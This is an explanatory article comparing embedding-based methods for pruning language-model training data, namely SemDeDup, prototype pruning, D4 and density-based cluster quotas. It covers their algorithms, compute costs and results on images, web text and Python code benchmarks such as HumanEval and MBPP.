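# Embedding-based data pruning for language-model training: SemDeDup, D4, prototype and cluster methods compared on code

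## What embedding-based pruning does and how its effect on code is measured

Data pruning means deleting part of a training set before training a model on it. Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in huge collections of text and source code, and processing each token takes computation. In embedding-based pruning, an existing model turns each document into a vector, called an embedding, so that similar documents get nearby vectors. Developers then delete documents according to where their vectors lie. The best-known rules are SemDeDup, prototype pruning and D4, which were first tried on images or web text, and two rules devised for source code, one that deletes small clusters and one that deletes files far from any cluster centre. The rules partly contradict each other, since prototype pruning removes the most typical documents and one of the code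 rules removes the least typical.

### Why delete training data

One reason to prune training data is the amount available. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most training sets, holds around 250 billion pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) points out that training on everything available may be neither feasible nor best. Much of the material is also repeated, and training on repeated data can be surprisingly wasteful.

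Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured how much repeated data harms training. They trained small models on web text in which 90% of the tokens came from documents shown once and 10% came from a smaller pool shown many times. They kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the pool, and therefore the number of repeats. An intermediate number of repeats did the most harm. A few repeats of a large pool did little, and thousands of repeats of a tiny pool usually did less than the worst case. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 repeats of some 4.5 million tokens. This raised prediction error by only a few percent, but a run without repeats would have reached the same error with about 67% of the compute. The 67% is a rough estimate because it relies on a curve fitted to six training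 runs. The finding that harm peaks at intermediate repetition is more certain. Earlier work cited in the paper found that repeating a whole corpus evenly, up to about four times, does almost no harm.

Those were exact copies, which are easy to find without embeddings. Documents with the same meaning but different wording are harder to find, and they may matter more as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 web texts, translated or lightly garbled each one, and compared the gradients, which are the directions in which training on each version would push a model's parameters. In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were no more alike than those of two unrelated texts. In stronger models they were clearly more alike, so the second version taught the model less that was new. The team also embedded about 190 million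 documents from an already deduplicated corpus and found that the number of close neighbours grows much faster in samples above ten million documents than smaller samples would predict. The evidence that this hurts training is less direct, because the team could not train models large enough to recognise duplicates in meaning and used exact copies instead.

### The common procedure

All the methods go through the same steps and differ mainly in the fourth.

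1. Embed each document. For web text, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, ran every document through a small open language model, OPT-125M, and kept the last layer's vector at the document's final token. For Python files, Yang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Data Quality via Synthetic Corruptions*, used StarEncoder, an embedding model for code.
2. Normalise each vector, which means dividing it by its own length. Every vector then has length 1 and only its direction counts.
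3. Divide the vectors into k clusters with the k-means algorithm.
4. Give each document a score, based on its distance to its neighbours, its distance to the centre of its cluster, or the size of that cluster.
5. Delete the documents that score worst, up to a chosen share of the whole.

Distance here means cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Once the vectors have length 1, the cosine is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Document A has the vector (3, 4) and document B has the vector (4, 3). Both have length 5, so normalising gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so their cosine distance is 0.04. A document C at (4, −3) normalises to (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with A is 0, so the distance is 1. A document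 at (6, 8) is at distance 0 from A because its vector points in the same direction, even though it was twice as long before normalising.

Many papers report the cosine itself, called cosine similarity, instead of the distance. A similarity threshold of 0.92 is the same as a distance threshold of 0.08, and A and B would count as duplicates under it. *CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on cleaning web data, points out that the same threshold corresponds to very different degrees of resemblance in different embedding models.

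K-means starts from k provisional centres. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each final centre is called a centroid. If A and B formed a cluster, the centroid would be (0.7, 0.7), and after rescaling to length 1 it would lie at distance 0.01 from each. Some of the scores need the centroids and cluster sizes that clustering produces. Clustering also reduces computation for duplicate-detection methods, which compare documents only within a cluster. The user chooses k. Yang and colleagues used 100 clusters for 12.6 million Python files, an average of about 126,000 files per cluster, while Abbas and colleagues used 11,000 clusters for web text.

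Papers report the amount of pruning in two ways. The pruning fraction is the share of the data deleted. *D4* (Tirumala, Simig and colleagues, 2023) uses the selection ratio, which is the share kept. A selection ratio of 0.25 keeps 25 million of 100 million documents, which is a pruning fraction of 75%.

### What the deletion is aimed at

None of these steps measures whether a document is worth training on. Each scoring rule instead assumes something about where worthless documents lie in the embedding space. Abbas and colleagues distinguish four kinds of worthless document, listed roughly in order of how hard they are to find.

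- Perceptual duplicates look identical to a person. In a code collection these are copies of the same file, perhaps with a different number of blank lines.
- Semantic duplicates have largely the same content in a different form, such as a sentence with some words exchanged for synonyms. The same function with its variables renamed would be a counterpart in code.
- Semantically redundant data come from separate origins but overlap in what a model can learn from them. The paper's example is two photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks. Among programs one might think of thousands of students' answers to the same sorting exercise, each adding a little less than the one before.
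- Misleading data make the model worse, so that deleting them improves it.

The second and third kinds have no sharp boundary between them, and the distance threshold determines how much of each a method removes. In C4, a cleaned collection of web text, a tight threshold matched template pages that differed only in a place name or a few other words. A looser threshold also matched advertisements for Nike shoes that shared no template.

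A wrong label is an obvious example of misleading data in a human-labelled dataset, but Abbas and colleagues concede that it is much less clear what would mislead a model that learns from raw text. Yang and colleagues give a testable definition for code, in which a set of files is low-quality if a model trained without it scores higher on the chosen benchmark. Quality then depends on the benchmark, so the same files may be harmful for one test and useful for another.

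Pruning rules contradict each other on how to treat a file's distance from cluster centroids. A file close to its centroid resembles many others, so it may be redundant. A file far from every centroid may be broken, or it may be the only example of something worth learning, and its distance alone isn't enough to tell which.

### How hashing differs

Most training sets go through a form of deduplication that takes less compute before anyone computes an embedding. The usual method is MinHash, which estimates how much literal text two documents share. It cuts each document into short overlapping runs of words or tokens, called shingles. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across both, so documents that share 80 of 100 distinct shingles have a similarity of 0.8. To avoid comparing full lists of shingles,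 MinHash applies a hash function that turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so the fraction of matches across many hash functions estimates that similarity. Albalak and colleagues report that the builders of the MassiveText corpus used 450 hash functions, shingles of length 13 and a similarity threshold of 0.8.

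Locality-sensitive hashing groups documents with similar signatures so that only likely duplicates need to be compared. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, removes exact copies first, then uses MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing to find candidate pairs. In most cases it confirms these pairs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. This check accounts for word order, which MinHash ignores beyond the length of a shingle.

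MinHash compares only strings, so it can miss a duplicate program whose variables have been renamed. When shingles are 13 tokens long, changing one token can alter 13 of them, and renaming a variable that recurs every few tokens alters nearly all of them. An embedding might still place the two versions close together, but this can't be assumed for code. When Yang and colleagues renamed variables in some places but not others in Python files, 89% of the files moved to a different cluster. The renaming also broke the programs, so part of that movement may reflect a real difference.

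Embeddings take far more compute than hashes, so Albalak and colleagues advise using them late, after filters that need less compute. Current practice follows that order. *MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta removed exact copies by hash and then near-copies by embedding, at a similarity threshold of 0.92. Together, the two steps removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly overlap between collections that all derive from Common Crawl. Tirumala and colleagues also ran MinHash on their web data before every experiment, so any gain from their pruning was in addition to what hashing had already achieved.

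### Two fair comparisons

Suppose a developer deletes half of a training set, then trains one model on the full set and another on the pruned set. If both models make the same number of passes over their data, the second takes half as many training steps and costs half as much, so the comparison shows how much performance the developer loses by saving that money. If both models train for the same number of steps, they cost the same, and the second trains on each remaining document twice as often. That comparison shows whether the smaller set produces a better model for the same money.

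Whether pruning appears to help can depend on which training length a paper reports. Abbas and colleagues trained an image model on 440 million captioned pictures and another on a half-size version without semantic duplicates. After the same number of passes through its data, the model trained on the pruned set scored slightly lower on a standard recognition test, at 68.27% against 68.74%. When its training continued to 75% of the full run's steps, it scored 69.21%, higher than the model trained on all the data.

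Training for the same number of steps on a pruned set as on the full set puts the pruned set at a small disadvantage, because its data are repeated more often. Tirumala and colleagues isolated this effect with random data. A language model trained for one pass over 40 billion tokens reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 16.27 on text from outside web crawls, while one trained for two passes over a random 20 billion tokens reached 16.39. A pruned set therefore needs to be compared with a random set of the same size as well as with the full set. When enough data exist, researchers can avoid repetition by keeping a quarter of a source that has four times as many tokens as the training run uses. Most of the experiments in *D4* do this.

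In the central experiments on code, Yang and colleagues trained every model for 56,000 steps, or about 67 billion tokens, on the Python part of The Stack, a public collection of permissively licensed code from GitHub. The full Python set has 20.4 billion tokens, so the unpruned run makes about 3.3 passes over it. Removing 20% of the files raises this to about 4.1 passes, provided the deleted files are of average length. Studies of repetition on other text found that four passes did almost no harm, so the extra repetition is probably a minor factor at this level of pruning.

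### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@1

Prediction error is a poor indicator of whether generated programs work, so studies of code pruning run the programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem provides the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, such as add up all the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check the result. OpenAI's researchers wrote the problems by hand because the training data came from GitHub, which already contains solutions to many published exercises.

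MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) came from Google in the same year. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write 974 short problems for beginners, each with three tests and a typical solution of five lines. They set aside 500 problems for testing and separately checked and repaired 426. Scores on the two versions are not interchangeable, since on 100 problems in both sets, their model scored 63% with the original wording and 79% with the repaired wording. Yang and colleagues use the 426 repaired problems and show the model three solved examples before each one, but none before a HumanEval problem.

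The usual score on both is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single generated answer. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes all the tests. If a model produces n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, Chen and colleagues estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and average over the problems. For k = 1 this reduces to c/n, so 50 correct answers out of 200 count as 0.25. Many studies generate only one answer, always taking the most probable next token. Each problem then counts as either 0 or 1, and one problem more or less moves the HumanEval score by 0.6 percentage points and the score on the 426 MBPP problems by 0.2. Passing the tests is also weaker than being right. A stricter version, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*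 (2026), and so rejects many faulty programs that the original tests let through.

HumanEval and MBPP have long been too easy for leading models. In 2021, the best model trained on general GitHub code solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one answer per problem. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), the best single model reaches 97.4% on the Python part of a multilingual version of HumanEval and 86.2% on MBPP. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of AI-assisted programming by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, describes the early coding benchmarks as saturated. This matters less for comparing training sets, because the models in such comparisons are small. Yang and colleagues' model has 1.5 billion parameters and, when trained on unpruned data, solves 25.0% of HumanEval and 33.4% of MBPP, so its scores have ample room to rise or fall. Zhao and colleagues still include HumanEval+ and MBPP among the twenty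 benchmarks they use to rank candidate data mixtures after short training runs of 50 billion tokens.

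## SemDeDup: removing near-copies in meaning

SemDeDup, short for semantic deduplication, deletes a document only if it largely repeats the content of another. Abbas and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published the method in 2023 and tested it on captioned images and web text.

### The algorithm

SemDeDup follows the common procedure through the clustering step, where it uses spherical k-means, a variant that rescales each centroid to length 1 after every round. The user chooses the embedding model, the number of clusters k, and a threshold ε (epsilon), the largest cosine distance at which two documents count as duplicates. The method then takes three steps within each cluster.

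1. Sort the documents by their distance from the centroid, furthest first.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of documents.
3. Go down the sorted list and delete each document whose similarity to any document above it exceeds 1 − ε.

The sorting determines which copy survives. Of two duplicates, the one further from the centroid stands higher in the list and stays, while the more typical one goes. (In the image experiments this choice made almost no difference.)

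Step 3 compares each document with everything above it in the list, including documents already marked for deletion. Suppose three vectors in a cluster point at 0°, 20° and 40°, and the cluster's other members pull the centroid to 60°, so the document at 0° is furthest out and comes first in the list. Vectors 20° apart have a similarity of 0.94, and the two outer ones have a similarity of 0.77. With ε = 0.08 the threshold is 0.92, so the step deletes the document at 20° for its similarity to the one at 0°, and the document at 40° for its similarity to the one at 20°. Only the document at 0° remains, although its distance from the document at 40° is 0.23, almost three times ε. If the centroid were at 21° instead, both outer documents would come first in the list and stay, and the step would delete only the middle one. NVIDIA's widely available implementation treats such chains in the same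 way, according to its documentation page, *Semantic Deduplication*.

Abbas and colleagues decided what share of the data to keep, tried two values of ε on a tenth of the clusters, and interpolated between them to hit that share. They didn't set ε by judging which pairs were really duplicates, so "SemDeDup removed half the data" doesn't mean that half the data were copies in any everyday sense.

### What clustering saves

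Comparing every document with every other takes about n² comparisons for n documents, or half that if each pair counts once. If k clusters are equally large, each holds n/k documents and needs (n/k)² comparisons. All the clusters together need

$$k \left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{k}.$$

Abbas and colleagues estimate that, for the 440 million images in their main experiment, clustering with k = 50,000 cuts the number of comparisons from roughly 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to 4.6 × 10¹². The table below repeats the calculation for the 12.6 million Python files that Yang and colleagues later pruned, using both the 100 clusters they chose and the 11,000 that Abbas and colleagues used for text. The last column adds the comparisons made during clustering, since each round of k-means compares every document with all k centroids. It assumes 20 rounds, the number that Abbas and colleagues ran on text.

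| Clusters | Files per cluster | Comparisons within clusters | Comparisons in k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,600,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 0 |
| 100 | 126,000 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 11,000 | about 1,145 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10¹² |

Raising the number of clusters from 100 to 11,000 cuts the work of searching for duplicates by a factor of 110, but k-means then takes so much work that the total goes up. The total, n²/k for the search plus 20nk for k-means, is smallest when k = √(n/20), which is about 800 clusters for this collection. The difference hardly matters in practice at this size. Yang and colleagues report that clustering their files took on the order of ten minutes on one GPU.

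The same trade-off appears in the timings for the 440 million images. Increasing the number of clusters from 10,000 to 70,000 raised the clustering time from 2 hours 36 minutes to 9 hours 2 minutes on 8 GPUs, but cut the pair search from 2 hours 20 minutes to 1 hour 10 minutes on 64 GPUs. With 50,000 clusters, the whole operation took 110 GPU-hours, under 1% of the 11,541 GPU-hours needed to train a model on the full set. The timings list clustering and the pair search but not embedding.

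Real clusters also vary in size, which the formula doesn't account for. The average image cluster held 8,748 pictures, but a few held more than 300,000. A cluster that large needs more than a thousand times as many comparisons as an average one.

### Duplicates in different clusters

SemDeDup compares documents only within a cluster, so two near-copies in different clusters both stay in the dataset. To estimate how often this happens, Abbas and colleagues took 2,000 of the image clusters and also searched the 20 clusters nearest to each. With k = 50,000, searching within clusters had found 94.6% of the duplicates at a threshold that kept 63% of the data, and 89.0% at a looser threshold that kept 40%. Both figures are slightly too high because the wider search stopped at 20 neighbouring clusters.

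The loss could be larger for code, since many Python files changed cluster when Yang and colleagues renamed variables inconsistently. If consistent renaming has a similar effect, SemDeDup would never compare most renamed copies with their originals, and lowering the similarity threshold wouldn't help. Nobody in this literature seems to have measured this directly.

### Results on captioned images

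The main experiment used LAION-440M, a filtered web collection of 440 million captioned images. Abbas and colleagues pruned it to several sizes, using only the images to decide what to remove. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with descriptions, on each version for 32 passes over the data. The main test was accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, without any training on ImageNet.

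Removing 37% of the images with SemDeDup left accuracy practically unchanged, at 68.66% against 68.74% for the full set. Removing 50% lowered it by just under half a percentage point. Random deletion did much worse, with accuracy at 66.12% after removing 40% of the images. With 60% removed, accuracy fell noticeably under both methods, to 66.90% with SemDeDup and 64.82% with random deletion.

Averages over 24 image tasks appear to favor SemDeDup even more, at 55.7% with 63% of the data against 54.1% with all of it, but much of that gain comes from a few tasks with erratic results. On handwritten digits, for example, accuracy was 33% with the full set, 49% with 63% kept and 23% with 50% kept, which looks more like noise than an effect of pruning. For the half-size set, the paper's task-by-task results average 52.4%, below the full set, while a summary table gives 54.6% for what appears to be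 the same run. These problems make the ImageNet figures safer to rely on.

In a separate comparison, all models trained for the same number of steps, and the one trained on half the data scored 68.92% on ImageNet, slightly above the one trained on the full set. Training on the same half had given 69.21% with only three quarters of the steps, so differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little. The results better support the conclusion that removing half the images doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy.

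LAION-440M suited SemDeDup unusually well because its builders had removed duplicates only by web address. For 30% of the images, the dataset still contained another image within a cosine distance of 0.00095, close enough to be practically the same picture. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. On a smaller, less filtered collection of 233 million images, keeping 55% with SemDeDup gave 63.6% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for a random selection and 64.6% for the full set.

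### Results on web text

The text experiments used C4, whose builders had already deleted repeated three-sentence passages, so fewer duplicates remained. Abbas and colleagues trained OPT language models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters for one pass over each pruned set. They measured perplexity, where lower is better, on held-out C4 text, on a mixture of books, Wikipedia, web pages and other sources, and on a collection of written tasks with answers. For comparison, they also pruned at random and with NearDup, a deduplication method that matches runs of words and removes 3.9% of C4. The figures below are for the 125-million-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

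| Data kept | Method | C4 | Mixed sources | Tasks with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No pruning | 38.95 | 47.13 | 29.60 |
| 96% | NearDup | 39.46 | 47.33 | 29.79 |
| 96% | Random | 39.51 | 47.75 | 29.95 |
| 96% | SemDeDup | 39.35 | 47.18 | 29.69 |
| 80% | Random | 42.16 | 50.66 | 31.65 |
| 80% | SemDeDup | 41.98 | 49.04 | 30.98 |
| 20% | Random | 87.09 | 95.05 | 60.63 |
| 20% | SemDeDup | 67.32 | 70.17 | 43.16 |

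SemDeDup beats random deletion in every row, and by more as the pruning gets heavier. With 96% of the data kept, it is level with NearDup, since the gaps between them are no larger than the variation between training runs. With 80% kept, it does worse than NearDup on the mixed sources, with a perplexity of 49.04 against 47.33, a gap well outside that variation. This contradicts a figure caption in which Abbas and colleagues write that SemDeDup matches NearDup while keeping only 80% of the data. However, because each model made a single pass over its data, the SemDeDup model had about a sixth less training.

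When 80% of the data is kept, SemDeDup's advantage over random deletion is small on C4 (0.18) and much larger on the mixed sources (1.62). One likely reason is that the held-out C4 text contains the same templates and advertisements that SemDeDup removes from training, so a model that has seen fewer of them predicts them less well.

Abbas and colleagues also measured how much computation pruning saves. They trained a model on the pruned set for more than one pass, until it reached the perplexity of a model trained for one pass on all the data. With 80% of the data kept, this took 5% less training than the full-data model. The 10 to 15% saving they emphasise requires heavier pruning.

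Embedding the corpus uses some of the computation that pruning saves. By the usual rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. Embedding all of C4 with a 125-million-parameter model would then take about a third as much computation as training a model of the same size for one pass over C4, which is more than pruning saves. Pruning gives a net saving when the trained model is much larger than the embedding model, or when many developers reuse the pruned set, which is how Abbas and colleagues justify the extra computation.

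The runs with 1.3 billion parameters add little evidence. Abbas and colleagues trained each only once, after lowering the learning rate to keep training stable, and the larger model had higher perplexity than the small one (46.16 against 38.95 on C4 without pruning). Deleting 4% of the data at random appeared to improve the larger model slightly on all three tests. With 20% of the data kept, SemDeDup again did far better than random deletion, but both resulting models were very poor.

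There is some reason to expect more from SemDeDup with larger models. Kazdan and colleagues, who showed that capable models draw similar lessons from a text and its translation, also derived an estimate of how many independent documents a training set is worth. If n documents express K equally common meanings, the effective number is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K},$$

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a model's training signal depends on meaning as opposed to wording. Take 100 million documents drawn from 100 million possible meanings. For a weak model with ρ = 0.1 they are worth about 91 million independent documents, and for a strong one with ρ = 0.9 only about 53 million. The formula rests on strong simplifications and remains untested on real semantic duplicates. It does suggest that tests on a 125-million-parameter model understate the cost of leaving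 such duplicates in.

### What it deletes from text

SemDeDup removes templated pages from C4 first. One cluster consisted largely of placeholder pages for named people, which repeated the same sentences with a different name. With 90% of the corpus kept, a sample from that cluster contained none of these pages. Many Nike advertisements remained at 90%, but at 20% a sample of them contained only a string of shoe names from a discount seller and an announcement of a Cristiano Ronaldo collection.

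*CuraWeb*, a more recent paper from the Chinese company Meituan, found the same sort of material in web text on a larger scale. The team ran MinHash over 23 billion documents, which left 7.97 billion, and then removed a further 19.4% by comparing embeddings. The duplicates were typically salary calculators for different states, tax pages for different jurisdictions, and repeat captures of a page that had changed slightly. In the most repetitive clusters, up to 99.96% of the documents were duplicates. When the team left out the embedding step, models with 3 billion parameters scored lower on benchmarks that covered knowledge, reasoning and reading but not programming.

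Pages like these can have nearly identical wording but different facts, such as different tax rates. The Meituan team had GPT-4o judge pairs of documents at different levels of similarity. It rejected 37.5% of pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more as false matches, and 85% of pairs between 0.90 and 0.92. The team therefore replaced the single threshold with a vote. Each close match adds 2 to 8 points to a document's score, depending on the similarity, and the team removes the document only if its score exceeds 10. Two documents that duplicate only each other therefore both stay. Voting lowered the false-match rate for pairs at 0.99 or more to 28%, which is still high.

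SemDeDup also leaves a good deal of worthless data in place, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, because it does not look for bad or misleading documents. In a code dataset, it would keep a broken script that resembles no other file, as well as one copy of a broken script that appears a thousand times. None of the experiments above measured coding ability. When Yang and colleagues applied SemDeDup to Python files, scores on both HumanEval and MBPP fell.

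### SemDeDup in current software

*ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing texts, applies SemDeDup on a small scale after MinHash, with 1,000 clusters and ε = 0.15. The two passes together removed about 80% of the documents. The embedding model can read only 512 tokens at a time, so the paper splits longer documents into pieces and averages the pieces' vectors.

NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data on GPUs, implements SemDeDup using the same steps as the original paper. Users can keep the copy furthest from the centroid (the default), the nearest, or a random one. By default, the toolkit makes 100 clusters and sets ε to 0.01. The default embedding model has changed since 2023 and is now EmbeddingGemma-300m, a 300-million-parameter model from Google, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

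Version 26.09 changed the pair search to save memory, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes for NeMo Curator 26.09*. The software now compares a cluster with 1,024 of its members at a time and stores similarities as 16-bit numbers. For a cluster of 126,000 Python files, a full 16-bit table of similarities would take about 32 gigabytes, while a batch takes about 0.26. Storing similarities in 16 bits rounds them to values that are about 0.0005 apart just below 1. This rounding is harmless at ε = 0.01 but coarse at 0.00095, the strictest threshold in the image experiments. NVIDIA advises using 32-bit numbers for thresholds that tight.

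The default threshold deserves more caution than the rounding. The Meituan team also chose EmbeddingGemma-300m, and GPT-4o rejected 37.5% of the pairs that a threshold of 0.01 admits. NVIDIA's introductory example sets ε to 0.07, which also admits pairs at similarities where the rejection rate was about 70%. These rates come from one web corpus and one automatic judge, so they may not carry over to other data, especially code. NVIDIA recommends inspecting the distribution of similarities before choosing ε, and the software can stop after the pair search to allow this. NVIDIA also doesn't treat semantic deduplication as indispensable, since its published recipe for Nemotron-CC, its own large web corpus, lists only exact, fuzzy and substring deduplication.

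## Prototype pruning and D4: removing the most typical documents

Unlike SemDeDup, prototype pruning deletes typical documents even if none of them is a copy. The rule comes from image recognition, where *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) argued that a large dataset contains more easy examples than a model needs, and that the easy examples are the typical ones. D4 applies SemDeDup and then prototype pruning, and its results on web text are the main evidence that deleting typical documents helps language models.

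### Hard examples and easy ones

The argument starts from a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A perceptron is a classifier with N weights, one for each number in its input. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the sum. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels P random inputs. A second, the student, is trained to recover those weights from the inputs and labels alone. The student's test error is the share of new inputs that the two perceptrons label differently. This equals the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180°, so an angle of 18° gives an error of 10%.

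Sorscher and colleagues prune the student's training data in four steps.

1. Train a trial student, the probe, briefly on all P examples.
2. Compute the margin of each example, m = y(w · x), where x is the input, y is its label (+1 or −1) and w is the probe's weight vector.
3. Keep the fraction f of examples with the smallest margins.
4. Train a new student from scratch on those examples.

The margin measures how easy an example is. For a probe with weights (1, 0), the input (2, 0.1) with label +1 has a margin of 2. It lies far from the boundary between the two classes, so slightly wrong weights would still classify it correctly. The input (0.1, 2), also labelled +1, has a margin of 0.1, and a small rotation of the boundary could put it on the wrong side.

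Whether to keep the hard examples depends on the ratio of examples to parameters, α = P/N. When α is large, training on the hardest examples works better than training on a random selection of the same size. When α is small, it works worse, and the student does better with the easiest examples. A few easy examples are enough to locate the boundary roughly. Hard examples lie almost on the boundary and help only to fix its exact position, which is of little use until the student has learned the rough one.

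The same switch appeared when the team trained a real neural network, the image classifier ResNet-18, on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The team scored each picture's difficulty by the errors that briefly trained networks made on it. Keeping hard examples again worked better when the team started with plenty of data, and keeping easy ones worked better when it started with little.

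A language model has no teacher, yes-or-no labels or margins, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how large a text corpus must be to count as abundant. The prediction is still a reason for caution with code. Yang and colleagues pruned a set of 12.6 million Python files, while the web corpus behind D4 has about 600 million documents. The code collection is therefore more likely to be small enough that typical examples are worth keeping.

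### Why a fixed fraction stops paying off

Without pruning, the student's error is proportional to 1/α, so cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as much data. This is a power law, and large neural networks follow similar laws with even slower improvement. Sorscher and colleagues found that keeping a fixed fraction of the hardest examples beats this power law only at first. As the original dataset grows, the error initially falls exponentially with the size of the pruned set, then returns to the same power law.

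As a rough calculation, suppose the student's error has fallen to 1%. It now disagrees with the teacher on 1 in 100 random inputs, and those are the most useful examples for further training. Nearly all of them lie close to the boundary, so keeping only the hardest 20% of examples raises the useful share to about 5 in 100. When the error has fallen to 0.1%, the useful share is 1 in 1,000 without pruning and about 5 in 1,000 with it. Pruning makes the useful share about five times larger at both points, but the share falls just as fast as it would without pruning.

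To avoid this, the developer has to keep a smaller fraction f as the dataset grows. With the best f at each size, each additional example keeps contributing about one nat of information (1.44 bits), and the error falls at least exponentially with the size of the pruned set. The original dataset has to grow much faster than the pruned set, so this saves training computation but not data collection.

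All of this assumes the probe ranks the examples correctly. If its weights are 10° away from the teacher's, then with a very large dataset, keeping less than 24% of the examples doesn't help. At 20° the limit is 46%. The examples nearest the probe's boundary are no longer the ones nearest the teacher's, so pruning harder keeps the wrong examples. The team saw a similar limit with photographs of house numbers when the probe had trained for only 4 passes over the data, but not when it had trained for 40. For embedding-based pruning, where the ranking is certainly imperfect, this implies that pruning stops helping beyond some fraction, but the theory can't be used to calculate that fraction.

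### Distance to the centroid as a measure of difficulty

Margins, like most other measures of difficulty, require labels, which web pages and source files don't have. Some of the other measures also take a lot of computation. Memorization, one of the best measures for images, is how much more likely a network is to classify an image correctly if it was trained on that image.

Sorscher and colleagues replaced these measures with an image's cosine distance from the nearest cluster centroid, treating closer images as easier. They embedded the images of ImageNet with SwAV, a model trained without labels, divided the vectors into 1,000 clusters with k-means, and removed the images nearest to a centroid first. This is prototype pruning, which the papers call SSL (self-supervised learning) Prototypes.

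The perceptron theory does not link distance from a centroid to a margin, so the case for substituting distance for margin is empirical. Inspecting the images gave it some support. Among photographs of black swans, for example, those closest to a centroid were nearly interchangeable, while the most distant were unusual.

The team then compared ten measures on ImageNet. Most did better than random deletion, but only a few, including prototype pruning, let the team remove about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Prototype pruning matched or beat memorization until 20 to 30% of the images had been removed, and then fell behind.

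The same paper compares prototype pruning with its opposite, which deletes the images furthest from their centroids. The team tested the resulting models on 17 sets of distorted or restyled images. The model trained on all of ImageNet classified 58.2% of these images correctly.

| Images deleted | Accuracy after deleting the most typical | Accuracy after deleting the least typical |
|---|---|---|
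| 10% | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| 20% | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| 30% | 57.8% | 54.0% |
| 40% | 57.4% | 51.6% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 49.8% |

Deleting typical images lowered accuracy only slightly, even at 50%, while deleting unusual ones lowered it by more than eight percentage points. The gap at 10 and 20% is small enough to be noise, but the trend at higher rates is clear. These tests make heavy pruning look somewhat better than it is, since accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures had already dropped sharply at 40%. ImageNet is also curated, so an unusual picture of a swan is still a picture of a swan. The same may not hold for unusual files in public code, so these results don't settle which of the two rules suits code.

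Pruning by distance also removed images from some categories much faster than others, because the images in some categories resemble each other more. The team therefore kept at least half the images each category would have had if all categories had shrunk equally. Results were worse without this minimum. The main ImageNet results depend on this correction, which requires labels even though the measure of difficulty does not.

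### A quota for each cluster

A later method replaces the floor with a quota that depends on how varied each cluster is. Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024), in *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters*, call it density-based pruning. For each cluster j they compute two average cosine distances, d_intra from the members to their centroid and d_inter from the centroid to its 20 nearest neighbouring centroids. The product of the two is the cluster's complexity, C_j. Its share of the final dataset is

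$$P_j = \frac{e^{C_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{C_i/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

A loose, isolated cluster with d_intra = 0.5 and d_inter = 0.4 has a complexity of 0.20, while a tight cluster close to its neighbours, with both distances at 0.2, has a complexity of 0.04. The first therefore receives about five times (e^1.6) the quota of the second. If a cluster has fewer members than its quota, an optimisation step redistributes the unfilled part as close to the intended proportions as possible. Within each cluster, the method keeps the members furthest from the centroid.

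The team tested this on LAION-440M, the collection of captioned images on which SemDeDup had its main test. They ran SemDeDup first, because duplicates dominated the clusters and distance from a centroid therefore said little about difficulty. That left 277 million images, which density-based pruning cut to 112 million. A CLIP model trained on these reached 64.1% on ImageNet, against 63.0% for the full collection, with 27.7% of the training computation. (One passage of the paper gives 65.4% and 62.9% instead.)

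The quotas account for less than half of this gain. When the team applied plain prototype pruning to the same deduplicated images, the average score over 38 image tasks was 48.6%, compared with 49.8% with quotas. With 166 million images kept, the scores were 50.7% without quotas and 51.6% with them. An advantage of about one percentage point at both sizes is some evidence for quotas, but only for models that match images with captions.

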